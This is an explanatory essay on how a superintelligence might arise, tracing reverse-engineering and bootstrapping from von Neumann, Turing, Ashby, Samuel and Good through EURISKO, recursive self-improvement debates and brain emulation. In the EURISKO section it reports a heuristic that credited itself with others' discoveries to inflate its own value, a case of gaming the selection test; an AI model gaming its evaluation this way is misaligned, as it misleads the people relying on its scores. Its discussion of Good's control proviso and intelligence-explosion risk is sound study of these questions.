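# Reverse-engineering, bootstrapping and the origin of superintelligence

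## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a machine, so far hypothetical, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Mathematicians and computer scientists have argued since the late 1940s about whether people could build one, and how. An old difficulty is that nobody can yet explain how a brain comes up with a proof or gets a joke, and it is unclear how people could build an intelligence greater than their own without understanding their own.

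People have looked for two ways round this. One is reverse-engineering, which means working out how an existing mind functions and reproducing it. The other is bootstrapping, which means using each generation of a tool to make a better one, starting from a tool that people made. If bootstrapping works, people may never design a superintelligence themselves, because a later tool would design it.

The puzzle also assumes, questionably, that makers have to understand what they make. Evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything, and farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Makers can sometimes do without understanding if they have a supply of variations and a way to tell the better from the worse. It is much less clear how far this approach can go when the product is a mind.

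### Where the bar stands

Human-level AI means a system that matches skilled people across most intellectual tasks, but writers differ considerably on the level required. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, requires only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It sets a much higher standard for superintelligence, which must at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who can spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in a tenth of the time or less. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine", which had to far surpass any one person, however clever, but not a whole research field.

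The choice matters here because the median person cannot do AI research. A machine could reach the human level that Genewein and colleagues describe and still be no use in designing its successor, though they expect the first human-level system to be superhuman at many tasks. A machine could also write excellent training code while failing at half of what an ordinary adult can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a threshold that fits the question better. This threshold, "R&D automatability" (R&D is research and development), is reached when AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people after that point, because new methods spread slowly or because regulation requires it.

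### Three claims

Discussions of where superintelligence would come from often run three claims together:

1. Humans cannot directly design a superintelligence.
2. AI tools can help people design better AI.
3. That help would compound without more human input.

Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose superintelligence is too hard for humans to design and AI tools are useless for the hard parts of the work. Then only the claim about human limits is true, and superintelligence never arrives.

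Or suppose that AI helps researchers as a spreadsheet helps an accountant. People could perhaps have reached superintelligence without AI, the tools get them there sooner, and progress stops when they stop working. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, found that the leading AI companies already use their own best models to help build better ones. Some observers see this as the start of a feedback loop, while others compare it to the earlier move from paper to spreadsheets. Both groups accept that AI helps, but they disagree about whether its contributions compound. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the help, though growing, is still too weak for acceleration to sustain itself.

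The claim about compounding can stand alone only as a conditional: if a machine could ever do the research, each gain would help produce the next. Someone could believe that, think every existing AI tool useless for research, and expect people to design the first capable machine by hand. That is roughly how things looked in Good's day, when hardly any AI tools existed. The claim that gains are compounding in systems now in use does depend on those tools helping with research.

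Successful bootstrapping also would not prove that people had needed it to reach superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get there from human-level AI: more computing power and data for existing designs, new kinds of design, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. Several of these could happen at once, so if a superintelligence appeared after years of AI-assisted research, it might remain unclear whether the assistance had made it possible or only made it arrive sooner.

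### Four routes to a machine mind

The most direct route is to design from a theory: define intelligence, then derive the machine that has the most of it. At the level of mathematics researchers have already done this. The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues take as their guide, rates an agent by its performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

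Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI attains the highest possible score. Unfortunately no computer can run it, because the calculation it calls for is uncomputable, and real systems can only approximate it from below. So people do have an exact description of an intelligence greater than their own. It gives them a limit to reason about and no blueprint.

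Copying the brain is reverse-engineering in the literal sense. It could mean finding the principles by which the brain works, or recording its wiring in enough detail to simulate it cell by cell. The simulation would require a lot of knowledge about neurons but possibly very little about intelligence. A faithful copy would be no more intelligent than the original, but it would be software. Genewein and colleagues point out that software, unlike a brain, can run faster on faster hardware, move between machines, and be copied without loss, memories included. A thousand copies of one good researcher, running at ten times human speed, could do a great deal of research but would still fall short of their bar for superintelligence.

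Search and learning don't need a blueprint. People specify a goal and a procedure that tries variations and keeps those that score better, and the procedure may find a solution nobody wrote down. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, both reached superhuman performance through learning, each in a single domain. The method needs a way to score results, which is easy to supply for a board game and hard for "good scientific judgement".

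The remaining route is to learn from what people have written and done. This is also reverse-engineering, but of what minds produce instead of the brain itself, and the material is plentiful. The obvious worry is that an imitator stops at the level of whoever it imitates. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that, in practice, people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that is already better than they are.

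### How a current model is made

Today's leading systems learn both by imitating people and by trial and error. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. People write the code that arranges and adjusts the weights, but they don't set the values by hand.

Most of the adjustment to the weights happens in pretraining. The program predicts the next fragment of a human-written text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the weights to make that fragment slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Predicting text well requires grammar, then facts, then some ability to follow an argument, and the weights come to encode all of these because each one reduces the prediction error. Developers then train the model further on expert demonstrations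 of good answers.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, an automatic check determines which ones succeeded, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. The check might run a program against tests or compare the answer to a sum with the correct one. Chan and colleagues credit this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. They explain that developers wanted it because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. The method also relaxes the limit that imitation places on a model's ability, because the check, rather than a human example, determines what counts as good. It may work far less well in biology, where a check may take months in a laboratory.

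All of this consumes computing power, or compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and investment in hardware by about 2.5. Algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute is needed to train a system to a given level of capability, has improved about threefold a year. The three factors multiply to roughly elevenfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. The first two depend largely on factories and money. Algorithmic efficiency comes from research, so an AI able to do research could affect it soonest. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to train a system to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on its original prediction task had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

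Researchers find such improvements mostly by experiment. They try a change, such as a different mix of data or arrangement of the weights, on a small model and estimate from the result how it would affect a large one. They can't try everything at full size, because a single large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Toner and colleagues divide the work by the two jobs that AI companies hire for. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code, keep the runs from crashing, look for bugs, and build datasets and practice environments. An AI system could take over much of the engineering while people still choose the experiments. Even a system that did both jobs could still have to wait for training runs to finish.

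Developers can follow this recipe without understanding how the finished model arrives at its answers. They can copy the model, pause it and read all its weights, and still be unable to explain what it does. This answers the simplest form of the puzzle, at least for systems that match or beat people in some fields. Whether the same recipe can produce a superintelligence remains an open question.

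### A compiler that compiles itself

Programmers were bootstrapping long before language models existed. A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into the instructions a processor executes. A compiler also has its own source code, which an earlier compiler can translate. *Makefile Targets*, part of the manual for the widely used free compiler GCC, describes the standard procedure. Suppose programmers have written a new version of GCC with a better method of translation.

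1. The old compiler on the machine translates the new source code. The resulting stage 1 compiler uses the cleverer method on whatever it translates, but its own instructions came from the old compiler, so it may run slowly.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source code again. The stage 2 compiler uses the same method, and now its own instructions are also a product of that method, so it may run faster.
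3. Stage 2 translates the same source code once more. Stage 3 should match stage 2 exactly, and the build process compares the two to make sure that the compiler works.

The cleverer method came entirely from the programmers. The second round may have added speed, which fits GCC's installation guide. The guide recommends the procedure because it tests the compiler more thoroughly and could improve its performance. The third round added nothing, and further rounds would add nothing until somebody edited the source code.

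Each version of a tool can therefore help make the next one without the tool ever improving. Likewise, retraining a language model with the same code, data and compute gives roughly the same model. Improvement comes from changing one of these. Unlike a compiler, however, a language model can propose changes to the code and data that developers will use to train the next model. Whether bootstrapping could lead to superintelligence depends on how good those proposals are, and on whether better models keep finding better proposals as the easy improvements run out.

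### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves how AI is made and each gain helps produce the next. The term does not specify how much of the work people still do, and writers have defined this in incompatible ways. Cunningham and colleagues find three uses of the term, which they credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising.

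The broadest covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay of November 2026 by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls this "weak recursion" and regards it as the historical norm: smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. GCC would qualify. "Strong recursion" in the essay's terms requires a technology to plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. (People do not manage it either. They teach their children, but they do not design better brains for them.)

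The second use is full automation, which is close to strong recursion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the phrase to Anthropic's much milder observation that AI was contributing to faster AI research. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The same article reports that AI writes around 80 percent of the code at both companies. The apparent dispute about the facts may be largely a disagreement over where the phrase begins to apply.

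The third use is defined by acceleration or feedback, whether or not people remain involved. Yudkowsky's own sense is close to this one. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, the improvement must increase the system's ability to improve, not just its ability to do its tasks. Under a looser definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a system must take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version in the next round. A system could meet that definition even if it gained less from each round than from the one before.

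The word "self" is also unclear, and Salvaggio asks what it refers to. It could mean one program rewriting its own code, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement loop can also run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, and asks writers to specify how much the people do and where. On that view, a company could improve its AI recursively without any individual model altering itself.

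"Without more human input" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that no people are involved, which is full automation, or that no people are added. The second meaning is closer to what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. A laboratory would have self-sustaining acceleration without full automation if it kept the same thousand researchers and the same computers every year but its models improved faster each year. Full automation could also happen without acceleration, if a laboratory had no researchers at all and its models improved more slowly each year because good ideas had become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility against Good, who thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines.

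Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter definition from economics, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ten years of progress in six months, followed by a plateau, would meet only the first definition.

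## 1948 to 1984: Can a machine surpass the people who made it?

When Good confidently predicted an intelligence explosion, he assumed that people could make a machine greater than themselves. Earlier writers had doubted this, for reasons that go back to arguments about God. Anyone who opens a watch and sees how the parts work together will suppose that a skilled watchmaker designed it. By the same reasoning, the far more complicated human body must have had a far greater designer. *Animals and Machines*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, notes that people now associate this argument mostly with William Paley's *Natural Theology* of 1802. Paley also raised the idea of a watch that reproduces itself in that book.

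If a maker must always be greater than the thing made, people cannot design a superintelligence directly. They cannot bootstrap one through a chain of machines either, because each machine could only make something worse than itself.

### Von Neumann's threshold

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann presented a reason to doubt that a machine could build another as complicated as itself. If machine A can build machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B, plus the equipment to read that description and carry it out. A should therefore be more complicated than B. Von Neumann found this plausible, but he pointed out that organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and that complexity has increased over long periods of evolution.

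His way out came from the logician Alan Turing, who had shown in the 1930s that one fixed machine can imitate any other, even one of twice its size, if somebody feeds it a description of the other machine. Von Neumann applied the same idea to construction. He imagined a machine in a reservoir full of loose parts, of about a dozen types, and gave it three components:

1. A constructor builds whatever machine its instructions describe.
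2. A copier duplicates any set of instructions without interpreting them.
3. A controller starts the constructor, then the copier, puts the duplicate instructions inside the new machine and releases it.

If this machine is given instructions that describe the constructor, copier and controller, it will build another machine like itself, complete with instructions, and the new machine can do the same. The machine follows the instructions to build the new machine and copies them separately, so they do not have to contain a description of themselves and there is no vicious circle.

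Von Neumann compared the instructions to genes. The instructions can also describe an extra device for the machine to build each time it reproduces. A random change in that part of the instructions alters the device but leaves the machine able to reproduce, and its descendants inherit the change. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the same history, von Neumann wanted machines that could perform useful tasks besides reproducing, and that would perform more complex tasks as they evolved.

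He concluded that automata (self-operating machines) below a minimum level of complication can only make simpler automata, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even construct "higher entities". He gave no figure for this level and admitted that nobody had clearly formulated the concept of complication. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) later proved a version of the claim. It ranks machines by their ability to generate others, and shows that this rank usually falls from parent to descendant and that a machine escapes the decline if and only if it meets a threshold. The proof shows that decline is avoidable, but does not show that machines will improve.

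Von Neumann saw nothing mysterious in a constructor that builds something larger than itself, because the instructions for the larger thing would presumably be larger still. The extra complexity comes from the instructions. If people write them, the question is again what people can design. If the instructions change at random, most changes will be fatal, and something has to select the few that help. Adding more parts also doesn't make a better mind. The lecture removed a logical objection to machines that surpass their makers, but it did not supply a method for building one.

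Von Neumann also gave a reason to doubt that people could write the instructions for a mind. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that somebody can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Building a mind this way would require such a description, and even recognising a triangle is hard to describe completely. The description has to cover triangles with curved sides, with sides only partly drawn, and with no sides at all, just a shaded interior. Recognising triangles is in turn a tiny part of seeing that two things look alike. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest complete description of visual likeness might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain.

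In that case people could not define the ability before building it. They would have to copy the brain or find a process that produces the ability without a prior description. Both looked remote in 1948. Von Neumann estimated that the human nervous system had around ten billion neurons, while a computing machine had a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of comparable elements.

### Turing's child machine

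In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered an objection that resembles the watchmaker's but concerns originality. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, had no pretensions to originate anything, though it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often took him by surprise. The view that machines cannot surprise us assumes that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences, which nobody does.

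Surprise is rather weak evidence of originality, since the answer to a long sum can surprise the person who set it. Turing did not expect to convince his critics by appealing to surprise, and his better reply was a plan for a machine that learns.

Turing first estimated the labour of doing without one. His test was the "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play it well, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, a program that merely passed for a person in conversation might take sixty people fifty years, or three thousand working years in total, provided they never had to throw anything away.

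Turing therefore proposed to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that programming it would be fairly easy. Teaching it might take about as much work as teaching a human child. Nobody would get the child machine right on the first attempt, so experimenters would build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

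The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but these carry little information, and how much the pupil could learn from them alone would be limited by how many the teacher gave. Turing also wanted a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders and state facts. He had tried to teach one such machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox to count the experiment as a success.

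Turing also expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. This contradicts the idea that makers must understand what they make, and it describes current language models well. He went further when discussing programs that examine themselves, saying that machines helping to write their own programs was a possibility of the near future rather than a Utopian dream.

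One of Turing's analogies comes close to the later idea of an intelligence explosion. A neutron that enters a small atomic pile sets off a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea given to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" like those few, but conceded that the comparison was not an argument.

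Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but his plan relies on the experimenter to judge which child machine is better. That judgment becomes less reliable once the machine surpasses the experimenter. A teacher can easily mark work that is worse than their own, but may mark a correct proof wrong if they cannot follow it.

### Ashby's argument from selection

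Games avoid this problem, because the rules decide who has won. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) observed that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program. Such a win proves less than it seems to, because a machine will beat its designer if it applies his own ideas about chess faster and more carefully than he can.

In a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a machine could show more design than its designer had put into it. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected writings, connects this question with an argument for God's existence that assumes the answer is no.

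Ashby's reply depends on treating design as selection, so that designing a chess player means picking one way of playing from all the possible ways. The designer might make only part of this selection and leave the rest to random variation. The machine then plays games, keeps the variations that win and drops the others. Each result gives it information the designer may never have had. After enough games, its way of playing reflects more selection than the designer did. The editor concludes that the machine's true designer is the person together with the environment. On this view, the rule that nothing comes out that did not go in can still hold, but the machine's experience counts as part of what went in.

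In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby extended the argument from chess to any problem too hard for people. He began by showing how easily ideas can be generated. A short equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from a set of 50, is one of about 2^73 possible strings, so 73 binary digits can encode it. If the collisions of air molecules are read as binary digits, left or right, then by Ashby's calculation a cubic centimetre of air produces the correct equation over a hundred thousand times a second, along with every wrong one. He argued that people admire geniuses for their ability to throw out the wrong ideas.

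He then needed to show that a person who can select a little can build something that selects a lot. In his example, a man chooses between two plumbers, Brown and Green, which takes one bit of selection. When he picks Green, his secretary finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits, because 2^15.6 is about 50,000. One bit of selection has led to 15.6 bits. The example is a little too convenient, because the extra bits came from the work of the people who had already compiled the directory.

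The machine that Ashby proposed does without a directory. It works as follows:

1. People state the result they want. For an economy, Ashby suggested fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year.
2. They build a selector that comes to rest only when those conditions hold, and connect it to the economy.
3. While the conditions do not hold, the selector lets a random source, such as a noisy vacuum tube, keep changing the way the economy is arranged.
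4. When the conditions hold, the selector shuts off the random source, and the arrangement stays as it is.

Nobody has chosen that arrangement, and nobody needs to have thought of it. Ashby had already built a small device that worked this way, the Homeostat, in which four electrical units acted on one another. Whenever their needles left the central positions, the device changed its own settings until the needles were stable there again. Ashby had taken its roughly 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, and he did not know in advance which would work.

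Ashby also proved that if the system ever settles, it settles in a state that meets the conditions. But it may take too long to settle. A problem with a thousand parts and a hundred options for each has 100^1000 combinations. Trying them all at one a second would take far longer than the age of the universe, and a faster computer would make almost no difference. If the machine can settle each part separately, however, it has only 100,000 cases to try, which takes little more than a day at the same rate. Ashby hoped that real social and economic problems would be closer to the easy case, and he acknowledged that the question needed more study.

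Selection can therefore find designs that no person had in mind, but people must still provide three things. The first is a source of variations rich enough to include an answer. The second is a safe and fast place to try them, which for an economy means a model, since few countries would accept random changes of policy. The third and most important is a test that recognises a good answer, because the machine will select for whatever the test actually rewards. TIME's *Science* compared Ashby's amplifier to the engine of a bulldozer, which multiplies its operator's strength. The comparison is fair as long as the person using the amplifier can tell what it should aim for.

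### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, used this kind of learning in a program that played checkers, which he described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and chose its move assuming that the opponent would also play well. Each score was a weighted sum of features such as control of the centre and freedom to move.

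Samuel tried two ways of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions together with the scores that its look-ahead had produced. When a later search reached a stored position at its edge, the program could use the stored score. That score already reflected several further moves, so the program was in effect looking further ahead. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played like a fairly good novice.

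The other method changed the weights. The program played against a copy of itself. After each move, one side compared its quick score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead. Looking ahead is usually more reliable, so a difference suggested that the weights were wrong, and the program adjusted them. The other side kept its weights fixed during each game. If the learning side won, its opponent used the new weights in the next game. If the learning side lost too often, the program made a drastic change to its weights to get it out of a dead end. The program used 16 of the 38 features Samuel gave it at a time, and it could replace one that contributed little with another from a reserve list.

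After 28 such games, Samuel rated the program a better-than-average player. He reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who had written its program. A machine could therefore surpass its maker at one narrow skill, though Samuel was by most accounts an ordinary checkers player. The program won a much-publicised game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a strong amateur, but in 1966 it lost all eight games against two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury.

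The program found weights that Samuel did not know, but it could not invent new features. If success at checkers depended on something missing from his list of features, the program could not learn it by practising. (AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017, did learn its own features.) Samuel also fixed the value of being ahead in pieces, which gave the program a rough guide to which positions were better.

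The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew a much larger conclusion from game-playing machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), first given as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. He held that machines can and do exceed some of their designers' limitations. A player can work out every possibility in ticktacktoe in advance, he wrote, but chess and checkers have no complete theory, and neither do war and business. Players in such contests rely on incomplete judgments of who is ahead, and a machine can improve its judgments through experience. Wiener feared that people would give machines the wrong purpose and, because machines act so fast, notice too late.

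Samuel published a refutation in *Science* a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, it produces only what people have put into it. Its goals are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He accepted that programs might one day change their own rules, and even that machines might design better machines, but only after people had told them how to proceed.

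The two men were mostly addressing different questions. Wiener was right about skill, and Samuel's own program was good evidence for it, since nobody had programmed in the weights that made it win. Samuel's point concerned purposes. His program never had any goal except a higher score, but this would not have reassured Wiener, who worried about machines that faithfully pursue a goal people have stated badly. Samuel also made an exception that looks right in hindsight. He thought large networks of artificial neurons with unknown internal connections would be unpredictable, and that people would have to look at the matter much more closely if such networks became practical. He considered the networks of his day closer to a flatworm than to a human brain.

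### Good's argument

By the early 1960s, then, there were good reasons to think that a machine could outdo its maker at something. Good's contribution was to ask what would happen if the something were the making of machines. He spoke on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft that April, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gives an argument that fits into a few lines:

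1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. (Good leaves this step unstated.)
5. Conclusion: there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

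Good's best-known passage adds that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out this condition.

Much of the argument depends on the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. If it is, Good's definition guarantees that his machine excels at it. But developing a new machine usually also involves making parts and running experiments. Modern machines are built by large organisations with tools inherited from earlier organisations, whereas the definition only requires Good's machine to beat individuals. Many copies of it might outdo a whole industry if they were cheap enough to run, but the argument would then also depend on a premise about the cost of hardware.

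"Unquestionably" is harder to defend. Good does have a reply to anyone who thinks that progress would simply stop. Suppose, on an imaginary scale, that people with an intelligence of 100 have built a machine with an intelligence of 150. A designer at 150 with the same tools should be able to do at least as well as they did, so some further improvement is likely. The size of the improvement is another matter. Say that the machine designs a successor 25 points better, which designs one 12.5 points better, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine in the series is better than its designer, yet none ever reaches 200:

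150 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 200.

If every generation instead gained 25 points and took a year to build, intelligence would grow without limit, but at a steady pace rather than explosively. An explosion requires the gains to grow or the time between generations to shrink, even as the easy improvements run out. Good may have been right to expect this, but it does not follow from his premises. Later writers have tried to supply the missing premise or to show that it is false.

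His argument also starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human being, which people have to build without help from anything like it. Good thought that they would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. Much of his paper concerns the brain, including a theory of memory and meaning based on groups of neurons that become active together, an idea he adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. So Good expected people to reach superintelligence by something close to reverse-engineering, with bootstrapping coming afterwards. He did not need to ask whether a machine well short of human ability could help people build the next one.

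### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried something of that sort in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. It varied its concepts, looked for examples, and gave more attention to whatever seemed interesting. AM arrived at numbers, then multiplication, then primes. After that it produced less and less of interest. Lenat argued that heuristics suited to sets were poor guides to numbers, and that AM had no way to find new ones.

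EURISKO was meant to find them. Lenat stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a record with separate entries for when it applied, what it did, how valuable it had proved and where it had come from. A heuristic could therefore work on other heuristics. One of them, which could even be applied to itself, looked for rules that had occasionally succeeded but usually failed, and created narrower versions in the hope that one would keep the successes without the failures. EURISKO then tried the new versions, adjusted their value according to the results, and spent more time on those that scored well.

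This was Ashby's scheme of variation and selection, applied to the methods of search as well as to the answers. The results depended heavily on the test used for selection. One heuristic that EURISKO produced searched for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of their creators, so its assigned value rose steadily although it had discovered nothing.

The program's most famous success came in a tournament of the science-fiction game *Traveller* in 1981. Entrants had a budget of a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet of warships under long and intricate rules. Human players generally built balanced fleets. EURISKO repeatedly simulated battles between designs and changed the designs, and it arrived at a fleet of many small, slow, heavily armed ships. Lenat entered the fleet and won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a new fleet that EURISKO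 had helped to design. He stopped competing after the organisers told him they would end the tournament if he won again.

Lenat acknowledged that he went through the program's results after every twelve hours or so of running time, removed poor ideas and steered it towards promising ones. He credited the victory about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to EURISKO, and said that neither could have won alone. The tournaments are good evidence that a machine can help a person find designs that experienced players had missed, but much weaker evidence that the heuristics were improving themselves, because Lenat did some of the selecting. He also did not release the code at the time, so other researchers could not test how far EURISKO would get without him.

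It did not take off, and in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown considered why. They argued that AM's early discoveries owed a lot to Lisp, the programming language in which Lenat had written its concepts. Elementary mathematical ideas have very short definitions in Lisp, and a small random change to one often gives another meaningful idea. As the definitions grew longer, fewer changes made sense. Heuristics were worse still, because they were long pieces of Lisp code, which a small change usually turns into nonsense. EURISKO's separate entries were an attempt to make small changes to a heuristic produce something worth testing.

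On this account, the programs had been using knowledge their makers had built into the notation, and they slowed down as it ran out. To keep going, EURISKO would have had to devise new notations suited to its discoveries, and people were still doing most of that. Lenat came to believe that such a program also needed a vast amount of everyday knowledge before it could learn much on its own. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project in which people entered that knowledge by hand.

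## 1988 to 2026: Reverse-engineering the brain

The Cyc project had people type in knowledge that any human brain already holds. Other researchers hoped to build a mind by learning the brain's principles or by copying the brain itself.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of learning the principles of intelligence from the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by 2045 machine intelligence would cause a "singularity", a period of change too fast for people to see beyond. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview about the book, he expected powerful enough hardware to come first and the principles to follow from reverse-engineering the brain. Neuroscientists would write a mathematical model for each brain region that does the same job as the region. His early examples included models of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and of the regions that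 process sound.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the copying approach in *Mind Children* (1988). In his thought experiment, a robot surgeon measures the top layer of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that behaves the same way, and lets the patient press a button to switch between the layer and the program. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes that layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. The procedure requires knowing how nerve cells behave, but not how thinking works.

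### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned this idea into an engineering plan after a workshop in Oxford. It distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match the original's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that has learned from someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

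The roadmap has three steps:

1. Scanning. Technicians chemically preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice through a microscope. The workshop's consensus was that the images would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only around 50 nanometres wide.
2. Interpretation. Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons connect, and estimates the type of each cell and the strength of each connection.
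3. Simulation. A computer repeatedly updates the state of every part according to rules for how such parts respond to one another. A simulated body and surroundings supply sensations and carry out movements.

The rules describe neurons and synapses, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect thought to emerge from them. If the brain combines ideas through synchronised rhythms, for example, a correct emulation will produce the rhythms whether or not anyone knows what they are for. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the work would still need some understanding of function, because somebody has to decide which data matter and judge whether the emulation behaves properly.

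Which data matter depends on the level of detail. The roadmap lists eleven levels, from large functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Coarse levels require a good theory of what each module does, while fine levels replace theory with data and computing power. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. The roadmap's estimates for a human brain in real time show how much depends on this choice:

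| Level | What the emulation tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small segments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Level 5 plus concentrations of chemicals | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 to 2201 |

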